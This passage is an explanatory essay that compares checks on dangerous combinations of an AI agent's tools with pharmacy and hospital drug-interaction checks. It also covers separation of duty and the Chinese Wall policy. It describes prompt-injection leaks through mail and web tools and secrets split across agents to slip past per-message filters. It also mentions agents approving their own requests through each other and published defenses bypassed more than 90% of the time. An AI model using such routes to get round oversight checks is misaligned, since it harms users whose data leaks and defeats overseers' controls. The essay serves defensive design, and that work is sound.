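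A company can check whether its current list is safe with a single closure calculation, so it doesn't need a complete catalogue of minimal unsafe sets for that. The catalogue mainly helps a company that has to check many lists, which could prepare it once and reuse it.

### Dangerous rules that nobody wrote down

The closure and the catalogue can both be wrong if the rules are wrong or incomplete. The three rules for the office assistant omit two facts from Willison's account of the trifecta. Strangers can send instructions by email, which adds the rule ({*m*}, {*i*}), and a web request can carry data out, which adds ({*c*, *w*}, {*ℓ*}).

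With these additions, mail is unsafe with either of the other two tools ({*m*, *s*} and {*m*, *w*}), so the set of all three is no longer minimal. An employer who calculated correctly from the original rules might have removed the web browser and believed that the problem was solved, because two rules were missing.

Willison describes a dangerous combination that the developers of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork missed. Its agents could send email to the user's own inbox without approval. These messages could include images from outside websites, and opening one could send data to those sites, even though the email itself went only to the user. The danger came from combining the agent's permission to send email with a feature of the program that displayed it, and that feature wouldn't appear on any list of the agent's tools.

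*ChainCaps* measures how much this knowledge matters. The system blocks data from reaching destinations its source doesn't permit, and relies on descriptions of what each tool reads and where it can send data. In one comparison, it blocked every attack when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks with naive descriptions. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the quality of these descriptions is the main obstacle to using the system.

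Joint requirements are common. Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found at least one joint requirement in 42.6% of them (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench). These are requirements of ordinary tasks, and the figure does not measure how many combinations cause harm. In Spera's example of a travel agent, the software can look for the best price only when it has the customer's profile and the available flights and hotels. An automatic procedure identified many of the requirements, and Spera did not yet have results for two other benchmarks.

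The figure is more useful as a warning against banning all tool combinations. If more than two-fifths of these tasks need several capabilities at once, such a ban would stop agents from doing them, so a company has to identify the harmful combinations instead.

### How many combinations a reviewer faces

A list with *n* entries contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. The second number grows very quickly:

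| List | Pairs | Triples | Time to review all triples at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tools | 190 | 1,140 | 19 hours |
| 190 drugs | 17,955 | 1,125,180 | 18,753 hours |

One reviewer could check every pair of 20 tools in a morning and every triple in half a week. For 190 drugs, about the length of Utah's list, checking the triples would take one person roughly nine years of full-time work. Each added tool also takes longer to review than the last one, because it can combine with everything already on the list. A twenty-first tool creates 20 new pairs and 190 new triples.

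Pharmacists can check drug combinations more easily than an agent's owner can check tool combinations, because no patient takes all 190 drugs. A patient who takes eight has 28 pairs and 56 triples to check, and the pharmacist can wait until a prescription arrives to check them. An agent with 20 tools may be able to use all of them in one afternoon, so its owner has to consider the whole list in advance or have software check combinations as they occur.

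The counts also don't reflect order. Sending a message can leak a confidential file only if the agent has read the file first. An allowlist normally permits the two actions in either order, so a reviewer has to assume the worse one.

### Which combinations deserve attention

Most combinations of permitted actions are harmless. A calendar, a calculator and a spell checker can't leak anything together if none of them can send data out. In a census of 12,230 public MCP tools, Zhao and colleagues confirmed that 487 could take in outside content, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Only two could do all three.

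These counts imply that roughly one in 1,200 possible triples covers the whole trifecta. More than half of those triples include one of the two tools that can cover it alone. The easiest precaution is therefore to look for such tools first, since they are dangerous whatever else is on the list.

The true share is probably higher. Zhao and colleagues initially judged 5,666 tools potentially risky from their descriptions but could confirm only 1,062 in practice. About 30% of the servers required access credentials that were hard to obtain, and others needed complicated setups. More importantly, people don't choose an assistant's tools at random. An office assistant is useful because it can read mail, look things up and send replies, so its list of tools is much more likely to contain the trifecta than a random one.

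Labeling each tool by what it does makes the review manageable. For a list of 20 tools, a reviewer can judge whether each one takes in outside content, reads private data or sends data out, which requires 60 short judgments. If five tools take in outside content, four others read private data and two more send data out, there are 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 triples to examine instead of all 1,140 possible triples. Each of the 40 includes one of the two sending tools, so an employer might concentrate on those. Willison also considers the outgoing channel the easiest part to restrict without making the agent much less useful.

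*ChainFuzzer* (2026) narrows the search by starting with tools that can do serious damage, such as those that run commands or database queries, and tracing back to other tools that could supply their input. A language model then discards chains that no realistic task would produce. According to Jiang and colleagues, *ChainFuzzer* found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools in 19 of 20 real agent applications. Most applications may therefore have a few harmful combinations, even if most combinations are harmless.

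Whether tools are normally used together also seems to matter. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the only chain that never leaked data joined a web reader to a work planner and a tool for naming music collections. The researchers suggest that the model had no natural reason to use these together. Ordinary office work combines mail, files and messaging, so a harmful sequence of these tools looks much like a normal one.

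But the trifecta's labels identify only one kind of harm. An agent that reads outside content and can delete files can do damage without an outgoing channel. An agent that can both register a new supplier and approve payments could send money to a fraudulent account without reading anything private. A reviewer needs different labels for each of these harms, and can't choose them until someone has thought of the harm.

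### Several agents with separate lists

Dividing the tools among several agents may not solve the problem. If a mail agent reads the mailbox, a web agent opens outside pages and a third agent sends messages, no single agent has a dangerous list under the original three rules. But by Spera's theorem, if the agents can pass everything they have to one another, the group is unsafe exactly when the union of their lists contains a minimal unsafe set.

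Delegation makes that union harder to determine. An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, which may hand part of it to a third. *Bounded Agents* notes that existing standards can record who is acting for whom. These standards don't automatically narrow permissions at each handover or restrict how an agent combines them.

Treating all of a company's agents as a single agent would be too strict, however, because many of them never affect each other. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to identify those that do. While least privilege limits what each agent may do itself, Parisel's principle of least autonomy also limits what an agent might bring about through others.

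In Parisel's model, agent *U* may influence agent *V* if *U* can write to something that *V* can read, such as a shared queue, or if they can communicate directly. The agents therefore don't need a channel intended for conversation, as OpenAI's agents showed with the software mirror in July 2026.

Parisel then measures how far apart two actions are in the company's hierarchy:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *M* × 2^−(2*D* + 1)

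Here *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0, and *M* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 for sensitive resources. If *a* is in Finance and *b* is in Engineering, both within Operations, then *D* = 1 and, with *M* = 1.75, the distance is about 0.219. If only the whole company contains both, the distance is 0.875.

For agents that share a resource, the strength of *U*'s influence on *V* is the largest distance between anything *U* can write and anything *V* can read. If that strength reaches a threshold the company chooses, Parisel draws an arrow from *U* to *V*. An agent's effective autonomy consists of its own actions and those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. This definition is deliberately pessimistic, since an agent that can influence another doesn't necessarily control it.

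In an example with ten agents, Parisel describes a requester that writes evidence to a review queue and an approver that reads the queue and decides whether to release a file to the requester. The requester's own permissions are all within Finance, and both agents stay within the company's limit on a single agent's reach. Yet the requester writes the evidence for a decision about its own access, which Parisel's check flags as decision manipulation. The check also flags an agent that can both influence another agent and approve its access, and chains of influence that connect parts of the company that are supposed to stay separate.

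The check flags this pair only because the approver can read a deployment policy in Engineering as well as the review queue. Without that extra permission, the score would fall from 0.219 to 0.055 and the arrow from the requester to the approver would disappear, although the requester could still write the evidence for its own approval. A lower threshold would catch this case, but it would also add arrows elsewhere for somebody to review.

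Parisel didn't test the method on real agents and leaves the accuracy of its warnings to future work. The company must also supply a lot of information, including which approvals give access to which resources and which departments must stay separate. Like Spera's rules, the method misses any connection that nobody has recorded.

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu et al., 2026) shows how separate checks can fail. In a simple example, one agent contributes "12", another contributes "34", and a third joins them into the access code 1234. A check that looks for the complete code passes each half. The researchers built 480 cases in which several harmless-looking pieces formed a protected record and an agent proposed to send it somewhere forbidden. Software that checked the pieces separately let through 413 of the 480 forbidden actions. Checking them together blocked all 480, and the agents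 completed just as many permitted actions.

The researchers had made sure that every piece would pass its own check, so the 86% failure rate doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. They also ran a more natural test, in which language models wrote the messages that carried the pieces. An agent recovered the forbidden record in only 3 of 60 cases, all with the small model Gemma 3 27B doing the assembly. But the agents also delivered the information they were supposed to deliver in just 15 of 60 cases, so the low number of leaks was partly due to their poor performance. More capable agents would probably join the pieces more reliably, for both permitted and forbidden purposes.

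Checking the pieces together can also fail. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues spread a record across as many agents as possible. The combined check failed to recognize the record in 19 of 168 cases, even though every piece was available, because the messages no longer showed clearly which pieces belonged together. The software had no rule for blocking records it couldn't identify, so it let those cases through.

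## What do drug-interaction checks miss?

For decades, pharmacies and hospitals have used software to check for dangerous drug combinations, and researchers and journalists have tested how well these checks work in practice. Hardly anyone has yet done similar tests of checks for dangerous combinations of an AI agent's tools.

### How a check works

Suppose the patient who takes lisinopril sees a doctor, who starts to prescribe diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, for a sore knee. The software pairs diclofenac with each drug on the patient's record and looks up each pair in a database. If it finds a serious enough interaction, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and the harm it could cause, and often advises monitoring the patient,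 changing a dose or stopping a drug. A pharmacist may get a similar alert when dispensing the prescription.

Databases grade interactions by severity. Micromedex, a commercial database widely used in the United States, has four grades. Patients should not take "contraindicated" drugs together. A "major" interaction may be life-threatening or need medical treatment, a "moderate" one may worsen the patient's condition or require a change of treatment, and a "minor" one has limited effects. Lexicomp, another commercial database, uses letters. According to *Potentially Clinically Relevant Drug–Drug Interactions in Oncology Patients Receiving Chronic Opioid Therapy*, D means the prescriber should consider changing the treatment, and X means the patient should generally avoid the combination.

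An alert for drugs *a* and *b* appears only if:

{*a*, *b*} ⊆ *R* and {*a*, *b*} ∈ *K* and *g*(*a*, *b*) ≥ *θ*

Here *R* is the set of drugs on the patient's record, *K* is the set of drug pairs in the database, *g* is the severity grade, and *θ* is the lowest grade the hospital chooses to display. The check misses an interaction if a drug is missing from the record, the pair is missing from the database, or the hospital has set *θ* too high. Because it only checks pairs, it also cannot represent a harm that requires three drugs.

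### Drugs that are not on the record

A patient may buy ibuprofen in a supermarket, take a herbal remedy or use a second pharmacy that keeps separate records. *Opioids, Polypharmacy, and Drug Interactions* says that ideal software would connect to different pharmacies and health systems to get a complete list of the patient's drugs.

A few drugs missing from a patient's record can leave many pairs unchecked. If a patient takes ten drugs and the record contains eight, the software checks 28 of the 45 pairs and misses the other 38%.

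The harm this causes is hard to measure because researchers often work from the same incomplete records. In *Concurrent use of diuretics, angiotensin converting enzyme inhibitors, and angiotensin receptor blockers* (2013), Lapi, Azoulay and colleagues studied kidney injuries among UK patients who took anti-inflammatory painkillers with blood-pressure drugs. Their data covered prescriptions but not painkillers bought over the counter, so some patients who took ibuprofen would have been counted as not taking it. This kind of error tends to make a harmful combination look safer than it is.

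To estimate the size of this error, Lapi and colleagues looked separately at patients with osteoarthritis, who are more likely to get their painkillers on prescription. The results were similar to those for other patients, although this comparison included only 126 people who had taken the combination and had a kidney injury. That is fairly reassuring about the study, but a pharmacist still can't check for an interaction with ibuprofen without knowing that the customer takes it.

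Other facts can be missing from the record too. Most hospitals have difficulty keeping patients' pregnancy status accurate, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026). An alert about a drug that can harm a fetus may therefore not appear, even though the hospital has bought software that includes it.

### Databases that disagree

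Even with a complete record, a check will miss a dangerous pair that isn't in its database. *Similarity and consistency assessment of three major online drug–drug interaction resources* (Kontsioti, Maskell and colleagues, 2022) compared the full contents of Micromedex, the British National Formulary and the French medicines agency's *Thesaurus*. Together they contained 121,351 interacting pairs, but only 5.7% of these were in all three. Part of the gap exists because the databases cover different drugs, but even for drugs that appear in all three, the overlap was only 15.6%.

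Narrower comparisons give similar results. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates through three databases. All were for patients taking anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compared three databases used in Switzerland, and *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* compared four databases on herb-drug combinations in Vietnam.

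| Study | Interacting pairs found | In every database | In only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kontsioti and colleagues | 121,351 | 5.7% | 78.0% |
| *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* | 2,496 | 13.2% | 63.8% |
| Shareef and colleagues | 1,143 | 9.4% | 69.9% |
| *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* | 120 | 1.7% | 86.7% |

These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is. When only one database lists a pair, the others may have missed a real danger or left out something trivial. Kontsioti and colleagues point out that pharmacology predicts far more interactions than cause noticeable harm, and they found that the databases were more likely to share the pairs graded most serious.

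Disagreement about severity may matter more, because hospitals use the grades to decide which alerts to show. For the 130 prescriptions in the Emirates, Micromedex graded 343 interactions as major, Drugs.com 114 and Lexicomp 64. A hospital that displayed only major interactions would see more than five times as many alerts with Micromedex as with Lexicomp. The three databases gave the same grade to only 39 of the 107 drug pairs they all listed.

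One of the disputed pairs is the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac. Micromedex graded the interaction as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. Utah officials proposed that Doctronic's AI should not renew apixaban for a patient who had recently started a similar painkiller.

Shareef and colleagues didn't follow the patients, so their study can't show which database was right. Choosing the database with the most warnings isn't necessarily safer, since clinicians already override up to 90% of interaction alerts.

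### Tests with dangerous prescriptions

The most direct way to test a check is to enter a drug combination known to be dangerous. Saverno, Hines and colleagues (2011), in *Ability of pharmacy clinical decision-support software to alert users*, did this at 64 pharmacies in Arizona. They entered prescriptions for a fictitious patient who took 18 drugs. The test covered 13 pairs with important interactions and six pairs that don't interact.

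Only 18 of the pharmacies (28%) had software that classified every drug pair correctly. The median system detected 85% of the interactions, or about 11 of the 13, and the worst detected three. False alarms on the six harmless pairs were rare. The interactions were well established, so the failures came from the databases or how the pharmacies had set up their software, not from gaps in medical knowledge.

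The *Chicago Tribune* tested whether the warning reached the customer. A physician wrote prescriptions for dangerous pairs of drugs, and 15 reporters took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois and neighboring states, according to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017). The pharmacies failed to give an adequate warning in 52% of the tests. Pharmacy Daily gives failure rates of 63% for CVS and 30% for Walgreens, the best of the chains. One pair, the antibiotic clarithromycin and the cholesterol drug simvastatin, can cause severe muscle breakdown, kidney failure and death. *Pharmacies miss half of dangerous drug combinations* (Roe, Long and King, 2016) describes a pharmacy that sold a reporter both drugs within minutes and gave no warning.

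A pharmacist who gave no warning may have had no alert, dismissed one, or read it without telling the customer. The Arizona results suggest that the software caused only a minority of the failures, because the median system there missed 15% of interactions, far below 52%. But the two tests used different drug pairs in different states, seven years apart, so this inference is rough. The problem dates back to at least 1996, when a magazine ran a similar test in seven US cities and well over half of the pharmacies failed to warn the customer, according to the Picayune Item's *Don't rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1*.

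Nearly 3,000 US hospitals take a regular test run by the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that rates hospital safety. Each hospital enters 10 to 14 made-up patients into its working system. Licensed prescribers order drugs for them, including dangerous combinations and doses, and record any alerts. The score is the percentage of test orders that trigger the correct alert. Each hospital gets a slightly different set of orders, which makes it harder to prepare for the test without improving the system.

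Co and colleagues used this test to compare the Medi-Span drug database as its manufacturer supplies it with the same database as hospitals use it. They used results from 358 hospitals between 2017 and 2019.

| | Medi-Span with every alert on | Average hospital, 2018 | Range across hospitals, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories tested | 94% | 65.7% | 24.2–100% |
| Interactions between drugs | 100% | 78.0% | 0–100% |
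| Orders that could kill the patient | 100% | 81.2% | 0–100% |

The average hospital therefore missed more than a fifth of the interactions in the test, although it had paid for a database that contained all of them. Hospitals can raise the severity threshold or turn off whole groups of alerts, and many do to spare staff constant interruptions. The brand of electronic record system explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In a preliminary study of the 2024 version of the test, 16 hospitals in one health system used the same record system and drug database, yet their scores ranged from 26% to 89%.

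Employees of the company that sells Medi-Span co-wrote the study, and the company has an interest in blaming the hospitals' settings. But results varied widely among hospitals with identical software, which supports the study's explanation. Turning everything on to reach 94% would still be a mistake, because staff would then have to deal with every minor warning as well.

It is also unclear how much harm a better score prevents. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the rate of preventable drug injuries was 43% lower for every five-point rise in the score. If that held from 65.7% to 94%, about 96% of these injuries would disappear, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with good alerts probably also do other things well.

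About 88% of hospitals met Leapfrog's standard in 2024, up from 65.6% in 2018, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What's driving hospitals' medication safety advances?*. But the standard requires alerts for only 60% of common, serious prescribing errors, according to Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026), so a hospital can meet it while its system misses two in every five dangerous test orders.

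Some hospitals have stopped relying on alerts for the worst errors. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is usually fatal if someone injects it into the fluid around the spine instead of a vein. Co and colleagues describe hospitals that allow prescribers to order it only for injection or infusion into a vein. This is an allowlist that restricts an argument, the drug's route, and it doesn't depend on anybody reading a warning.

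### Does the "triple whammy" take three drugs?

Many interaction checks compare two drugs at a time, and *Understanding and preventing drug–drug and drug–gene interactions* points out that such software can't assess a combination of several. The standard example of a three-drug harm is a kidney injury that doctors call the "triple whammy". The three drugs are a diuretic, an anti-inflammatory painkiller and a drug such as lisinopril, which acts on the renin-angiotensin system, a group of hormones that regulate blood pressure.

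The kidney filters blood under pressure. Blood enters each tiny filter through one vessel and leaves through another. A diuretic makes the body lose fluid, so less blood reaches the kidney. The painkiller narrows the vessel leading into the filter, which reduces the flow further. Normally the body compensates by narrowing the vessel leading out, which keeps up the pressure in the filter. Lisinopril and related drugs relax that vessel, so a patient who takes all three may lose the ability to compensate.

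Lapi and colleagues tested this idea using the records of 487,372 UK patients who took blood-pressure drugs. Over an average of 5.9 years, 2,215 of them went into hospital with an acute kidney injury. The researchers matched each with up to ten similar patients who had not had one, then compared the drugs the two groups had taken.

Adding a painkiller to a diuretic or to a renin-angiotensin drug did not raise the overall rate of kidney injury. Adding a painkiller to both drugs together raised it by 31% (95% confidence interval 12–53%). The increase was 82% in the first 30 days and had disappeared after 90 days. The three drugs looked like what Spera's theorem about agents' tools calls a minimal unsafe set, because the extra risk disappeared if any one of them was removed.

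Later research found that the pairs were harmful too. *Combined use of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2015) studied 78,379 patients and identified kidney injuries from blood tests instead of hospital codes, which miss milder cases. The recorded rate was almost ten times as high as in Lapi and colleagues' study. A painkiller raised the rate by 60% in patients on a renin-angiotensin drug, by 64% in patients on a diuretic and by 64% in patients on both.

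The three-drug combination still caused more injuries, because patients on both blood-pressure drugs had a higher risk to begin with. If *r* is the yearly risk without the painkiller and *RR* is the rate ratio, the number of patients who must take the painkiller for a year to cause one extra injury is roughly:

*N* = 1 / (*r* × (*RR* − 1))

The study gives *N* as 158 for patients on both drugs and over 300 for patients on one. With *RR* = 1.64, these figures imply starting risks of about 10 and less than 6 injuries per 1,000 patients a year, respectively. So whether the three drugs "interact" depends on the measure. The third drug doesn't increase the painkiller's relative effect, but the number of extra injuries is about twice as high.

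The Japanese study *NSAID-Induced acute kidney injury risk in patients on renin-angiotensin system inhibitors* (Kunitsu, Hira and colleagues, 2025) followed 41,904 patients who started a painkiller while already taking both blood-pressure drugs. They had 20.0 kidney injuries per 1,000 person-years, compared with 9.6 among patients who took only the two blood-pressure drugs. This confirms that adding the painkiller is dangerous for such patients, but it doesn't show that the danger depends on taking all three drugs.

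The team's next study, *Drug-specific risks of acute kidney injury associated with triple whammy therapy* (Kunitsu, Abe and colleagues, 2026), addressed that question by comparing different periods for the same patient, so lasting differences between patients could not distort the result. The rate of kidney injury on all three drugs was nearly the same as on a diuretic and a painkiller alone (ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.86–1.19). The team concluded that the diuretic and painkiller together cause most of the danger.

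Comparing patients with themselves still leaves some bias, because doctors change prescriptions when a patient gets sicker. The rate of kidney injury was nearly ten times as high when patients took a diuretic as when they took none of the three drugs, and the illness that led to the prescription probably explains some of that difference. When the researchers counted only each patient's first injury, the rate on all three drugs was 59% lower than on the diuretic and painkiller alone. It seems more likely that doctors had stopped the renin-angiotensin drug in the sickest patients than that the drug protected the kidneys so strongly.

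The best-known example of a three-drug harm is therefore weaker evidence for three-way checks than it appears. If the diuretic and the painkiller are the main cause, ordinary software can catch the problem by listing that pair. If Lapi and colleagues were right, the software can catch it only by also warning many patients who take a fairly safe pair.

Any check also has to happen quickly. In earlier work, Kunitsu's team found that the injury typically appeared 6.5 days after the patient started the painkiller. The two-week blood test in the illustrative lisinopril protocol would often be too late, and buying ibuprofen doesn't trigger a test at all.

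### Interactions that nobody has found yet

A database can't include an interaction that is still unknown, and trials before approval are often too small to reveal one. Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials, and 60 of them also take a particular older drug. If the combination seriously harms one patient in 100, there is about a 55% chance (0.99^60) that none of the 60 is harmed. Trials can miss many other dangerous combinations in the same way.

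Paroxetine, an antidepressant, and pravastatin, which lowers cholesterol, had both been on the US market for almost two decades when researchers mining side-effect reports linked the combination to high blood sugar in 2011. The review *Statins and Antidepressants* (2022) says that taking the two together may raise blood sugar, which could matter for patients at risk of diabetes.

This kind of search looks for side effects that appear unusually often in reports about a drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio:

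*ROR* = (*a* / *b*) / (*c* / *d*)

Here *a* is the number of reports about the drug that mention the side effect, *b* is the number that don't, and *c* and *d* are the same counts for all other drugs. A value well above 1 is a reason to investigate. For high blood sugar, pravastatin's value was only 0.75 in US reports from 2004 to 2024, according to *Risk of hyperglycemia with different statins by type and dose*. Examining pravastatin alone would have revealed nothing suspicious, so researchers had to look for patients who took both drugs.

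The *Chicago Tribune* used a similar method before its pharmacy test. Its reporters worked with scientists to mine data and identified four drug combinations associated with a heart condition that can lead to a fatal irregular rhythm, according to CJR. Such findings are leads rather than proof, because doctors and patients don't report every side effect and publicity about a drug can produce a wave of reports.

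Sometimes a drug has so many dangerous interactions that withdrawing it is easier than listing them. Mibefradil, a blood-pressure drug, reached the US market in 1997. It slows the breakdown of many other medicines, including simvastatin, which can then build up to harmful levels. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 1998, when the list of drugs to avoid taking with it had grown to more than two dozen. Other blood-pressure drugs were available, so patients lost little. A company could likewise remove a tool from an agent if the tool is dangerous in combination with many others and easy to replace.

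### How far the comparison with agents holds

Checks on agents' tools have much the same weaknesses. A company's list of tools can omit a feature that sends data out, just as a patient's record can omit ibuprofen. Two agents with separate logs resemble two pharmacies with separate records. Checking in pairs may work even less well for tools than for drugs, because a leak of private data can require three permissions that are harmless two at a time, while the kidney injury may come mostly from one pair. People also tend to discover dangerous tool combinations after the tools are in use.

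But drugs don't look for gaps in a database. If the software misses 15% of dangerous pairs, as the median system in Arizona did, a patient who happens to take one dangerous pair has roughly a 15% chance of getting no warning. An attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeded would be:

1 − 0.85^*k*

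The chance that at least one attack gets past the check is 39% after three attempts and 80% after ten. An attacker who already knows which combination the check misses needs only one attempt. A failure rate that a hospital might tolerate can therefore be far too high for an agent that reads messages from strangers. Stopping the agent after a few refusals, as Claude Code's auto mode does, helps because it limits the number of attempts.

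It is easier to find out what went wrong with an agent than with a patient. The kidney researchers had to infer from prescriptions whether patients had taken their drugs, and no one can rerun a patient's month without the painkiller. Software can log every tool call that passes through a check. A developer can then rerun the task without one permission, as Aletheia does, and see whether the harm still occurs. This takes several runs because a language model may act differently each time. The log also has to cover what scripts do after they start, or it will be incomplete, like the prescription records.

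Developers' findings about which tools are safe to combine may not last as long as findings about drug interactions. If two drugs are known to interact, that usually remains true for as long as people take them, but a tool can change with its next update, which may make a safe combination dangerous.

Companies that use agents could copy the Leapfrog test almost directly. They could regularly give the installed agent fictitious tasks that contain known dangerous combinations, vary the tasks each time, and count how many the check stops. The Medi-Span results are a good reason to test the agent with the company's own settings, since a supplier's score of 94% was a poor predictor of what an individual hospital's system would catch.

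## Can rules about combinations stop what single entries let through?

A drug-interaction check takes account of what the patient already takes, and a check on an AI agent can likewise take account of what the agent has already done. A plain allowlist requires only that *a* ∈ *L*. The stricter rule is:

*a* runs only if *a* ∈ *L* and *h* · *a* ∈ *S*

Here *h* is the sequence of actions so far, *h* · *a* is that sequence with *a* added at the end, and *S* is the set of sequences the company permits. If *S* contains every sequence of listed actions, the second condition has no effect and the rule is an ordinary allowlist.

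Suppose *S* excludes every sequence in which the office assistant sends a message after both reading private mail and opening an outside web page. The assistant can send messages at the start of a session and after reading mail, but once it has also opened an outside page, the software blocks further messages. The employer can keep all three tools on the list because the rule only prevents sending after the other two have been used.

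For some tasks, a list fixed in advance can't be restrictive enough. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The shortest workable list lets the agent look up transactions and send any amount to anyone. It can't be limited to the right recipient because nobody can name that person in advance. A rule that uses the agent's history can require it to look up the transactions first, then let it send only an amount that appears in them, and only to a sender who does.

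### Keeping two permissions apart

Accountants used a version of this idea, called separation of duty, long before computers. It requires several people to take part in a sensitive task, so that nobody can complete it alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, use the example of a company that buys goods in four steps: ordering the goods, matching the invoice to the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorizing payment. The company might require at least three people across the four steps and forbid whoever orders the goods from authorizing the payment.

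Software can enforce this by keeping a history of each purchase and refusing a step to anyone who has already done a conflicting one. Alternatively, the company can assign permissions so that no small group holds all of them at once. This needs no history, but it can fail when permissions change. Suppose Bob places an order, then moves to a job in which he can authorize payments but no longer order goods. He never holds both permissions at once, but he can authorize payment for his own order. An agent whose permissions change during a task could do the same.

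Separation of duty can also be hard to verify. If *T* is the set of permissions needed for the task and the policy requires at least *k* people, then for every group *G* of *k* − 1 users:

*T* ⊄ ⋃ perm(*u*), over all *u* ∈ *G*

When *k* = 2, the software only has to check each user separately. With 100 users and *k* = 6, there are 75,287,520 groups of five to check. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri proved that the general problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

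Companies therefore tend to use simpler constraints, such as "nobody may be both a buyer and a payer". Software can check these quickly, but working out whether a set of them enforces the intended policy is also coNP-complete. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri note that existing logic solvers often handle such problems well. But in *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model*, Tan and Ray (2025) studied a related problem in a newer access-control model and found that real examples of mutually exclusive attributes pushed their algorithm close to its worst case. The difficulty matters more for a large company than for an office with ten agents, which has only 1,024 possible groups to check.

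Dividing a task between agents does not always provide an independent check. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites Microsoft guidance in which one agent prepares financial transactions and another validates them. It also cites the objection that agents can approve their own requests by routing them through each other. Similarly, Parisel treats any direct channel between two agents as two-way because even a returned result can carry instructions back. Separation of duty also works best when the people or agents involved are unlikely to make the same mistake. One well-written deception could fool two agents that run on the same model and read the same supplier's invoice.

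### The Chinese Wall

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized the rule that financial analysts must not advise a company if they have inside knowledge of its competitor. Each company's files form one dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. A new analyst may open any file. After reading Oil Company A's files, the analyst can still read Bank A's, but the software blocks Oil Company B's. If the analyst had read Oil Company B's files first, the software would block Oil Company A's instead.

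An analyst may read file *o* only if, for every file *o*′ that the analyst has already read:

company(*o*) = company(*o*′) or class(*o*) ≠ class(*o*′)

Brewer and Nash explain why a fixed set of permissions can't replace this rule. If an analyst falls ill, whether a colleague may take over the client depends on which files that colleague has already opened, and a list of permissions doesn't record that.

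The reading rule alone lets information leak through a third dataset. One analyst could copy facts about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, where a colleague who works for Oil Company B could read them. Brewer and Nash therefore added a rule that an analyst may write to a company's dataset only if the analyst can't read confidential files about any other company. This stops the leak, but an analyst with access to both Oil Company A and Bank A can't write to either dataset.

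The policy is easier to follow with agents than with people. A firm that advises five competing car makers needs at least five analysts, because people can't forget what they have read. An agent can start a new session with an empty context, so one model could serve all five clients in separate sessions. The sessions must not share saved notes, long-term memory or a working folder, because any of these could carry one client's information into another client's session.

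### The Rule of Two in an office

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple rule of this kind for prompt injection. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injected instructions, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

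An agent that needs all three should not work alone. It needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

The office assistant's mailbox alone gives it both A and B. The rule at the start of this section, which waited for an outside web page before it blocked messages, was therefore too weak. The employer has three ways to comply, with different effects on the task of reading a supplier's message and telling a colleague about the delay:

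| Property removed | Change to the assistant | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Fails unless the supplier counts as trusted |
| B | It works without the mailbox and internal files | Fails, because the supplier's message is in the mailbox |
| C | It sends messages only to trusted recipients and needs approval for other messages and for file edits | Works, because the recipient is a colleague |

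Restricting C is the best choice here. An agent may also switch from one combination of capabilities to another during a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet without access to private data, then gains access to internal systems and loses the ability to communicate. The switch has to be one-way, because any hidden instruction from the web is still in the agent's context.

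Willison welcomed the rule because C also covers actions such as deleting a file, which the lethal trifecta leaves out. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) also gives a reason to limit what an agent can do instead of trying to detect attacks. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defenses and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the defenses had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

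Willison then updated *New prompt injection papers* with an objection to Meta's diagram, which had labeled the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads untrusted text and can change things can do harm without any private data, for instance by sending hundreds of customers a false notice. Meta's researchers accepted the point, changed the diagram and described the rule as a minimum. The objection depends partly on how broadly a company defines "sensitive systems" under B. If the customer mailing list counts, the agent already has all three properties.

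The other two pairs can also cause harm. An agent with B and C can mistakenly send a confidential file to the wrong colleague, with no attacker involved. An agent with A and B can give its user a false summary, and the user may act on it. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes, excessive privileges or misinformation in an answer, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning. Meta also expects the rule to suit some useful agents badly, such as background processes that can't keep stopping for approval.

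### Following the data

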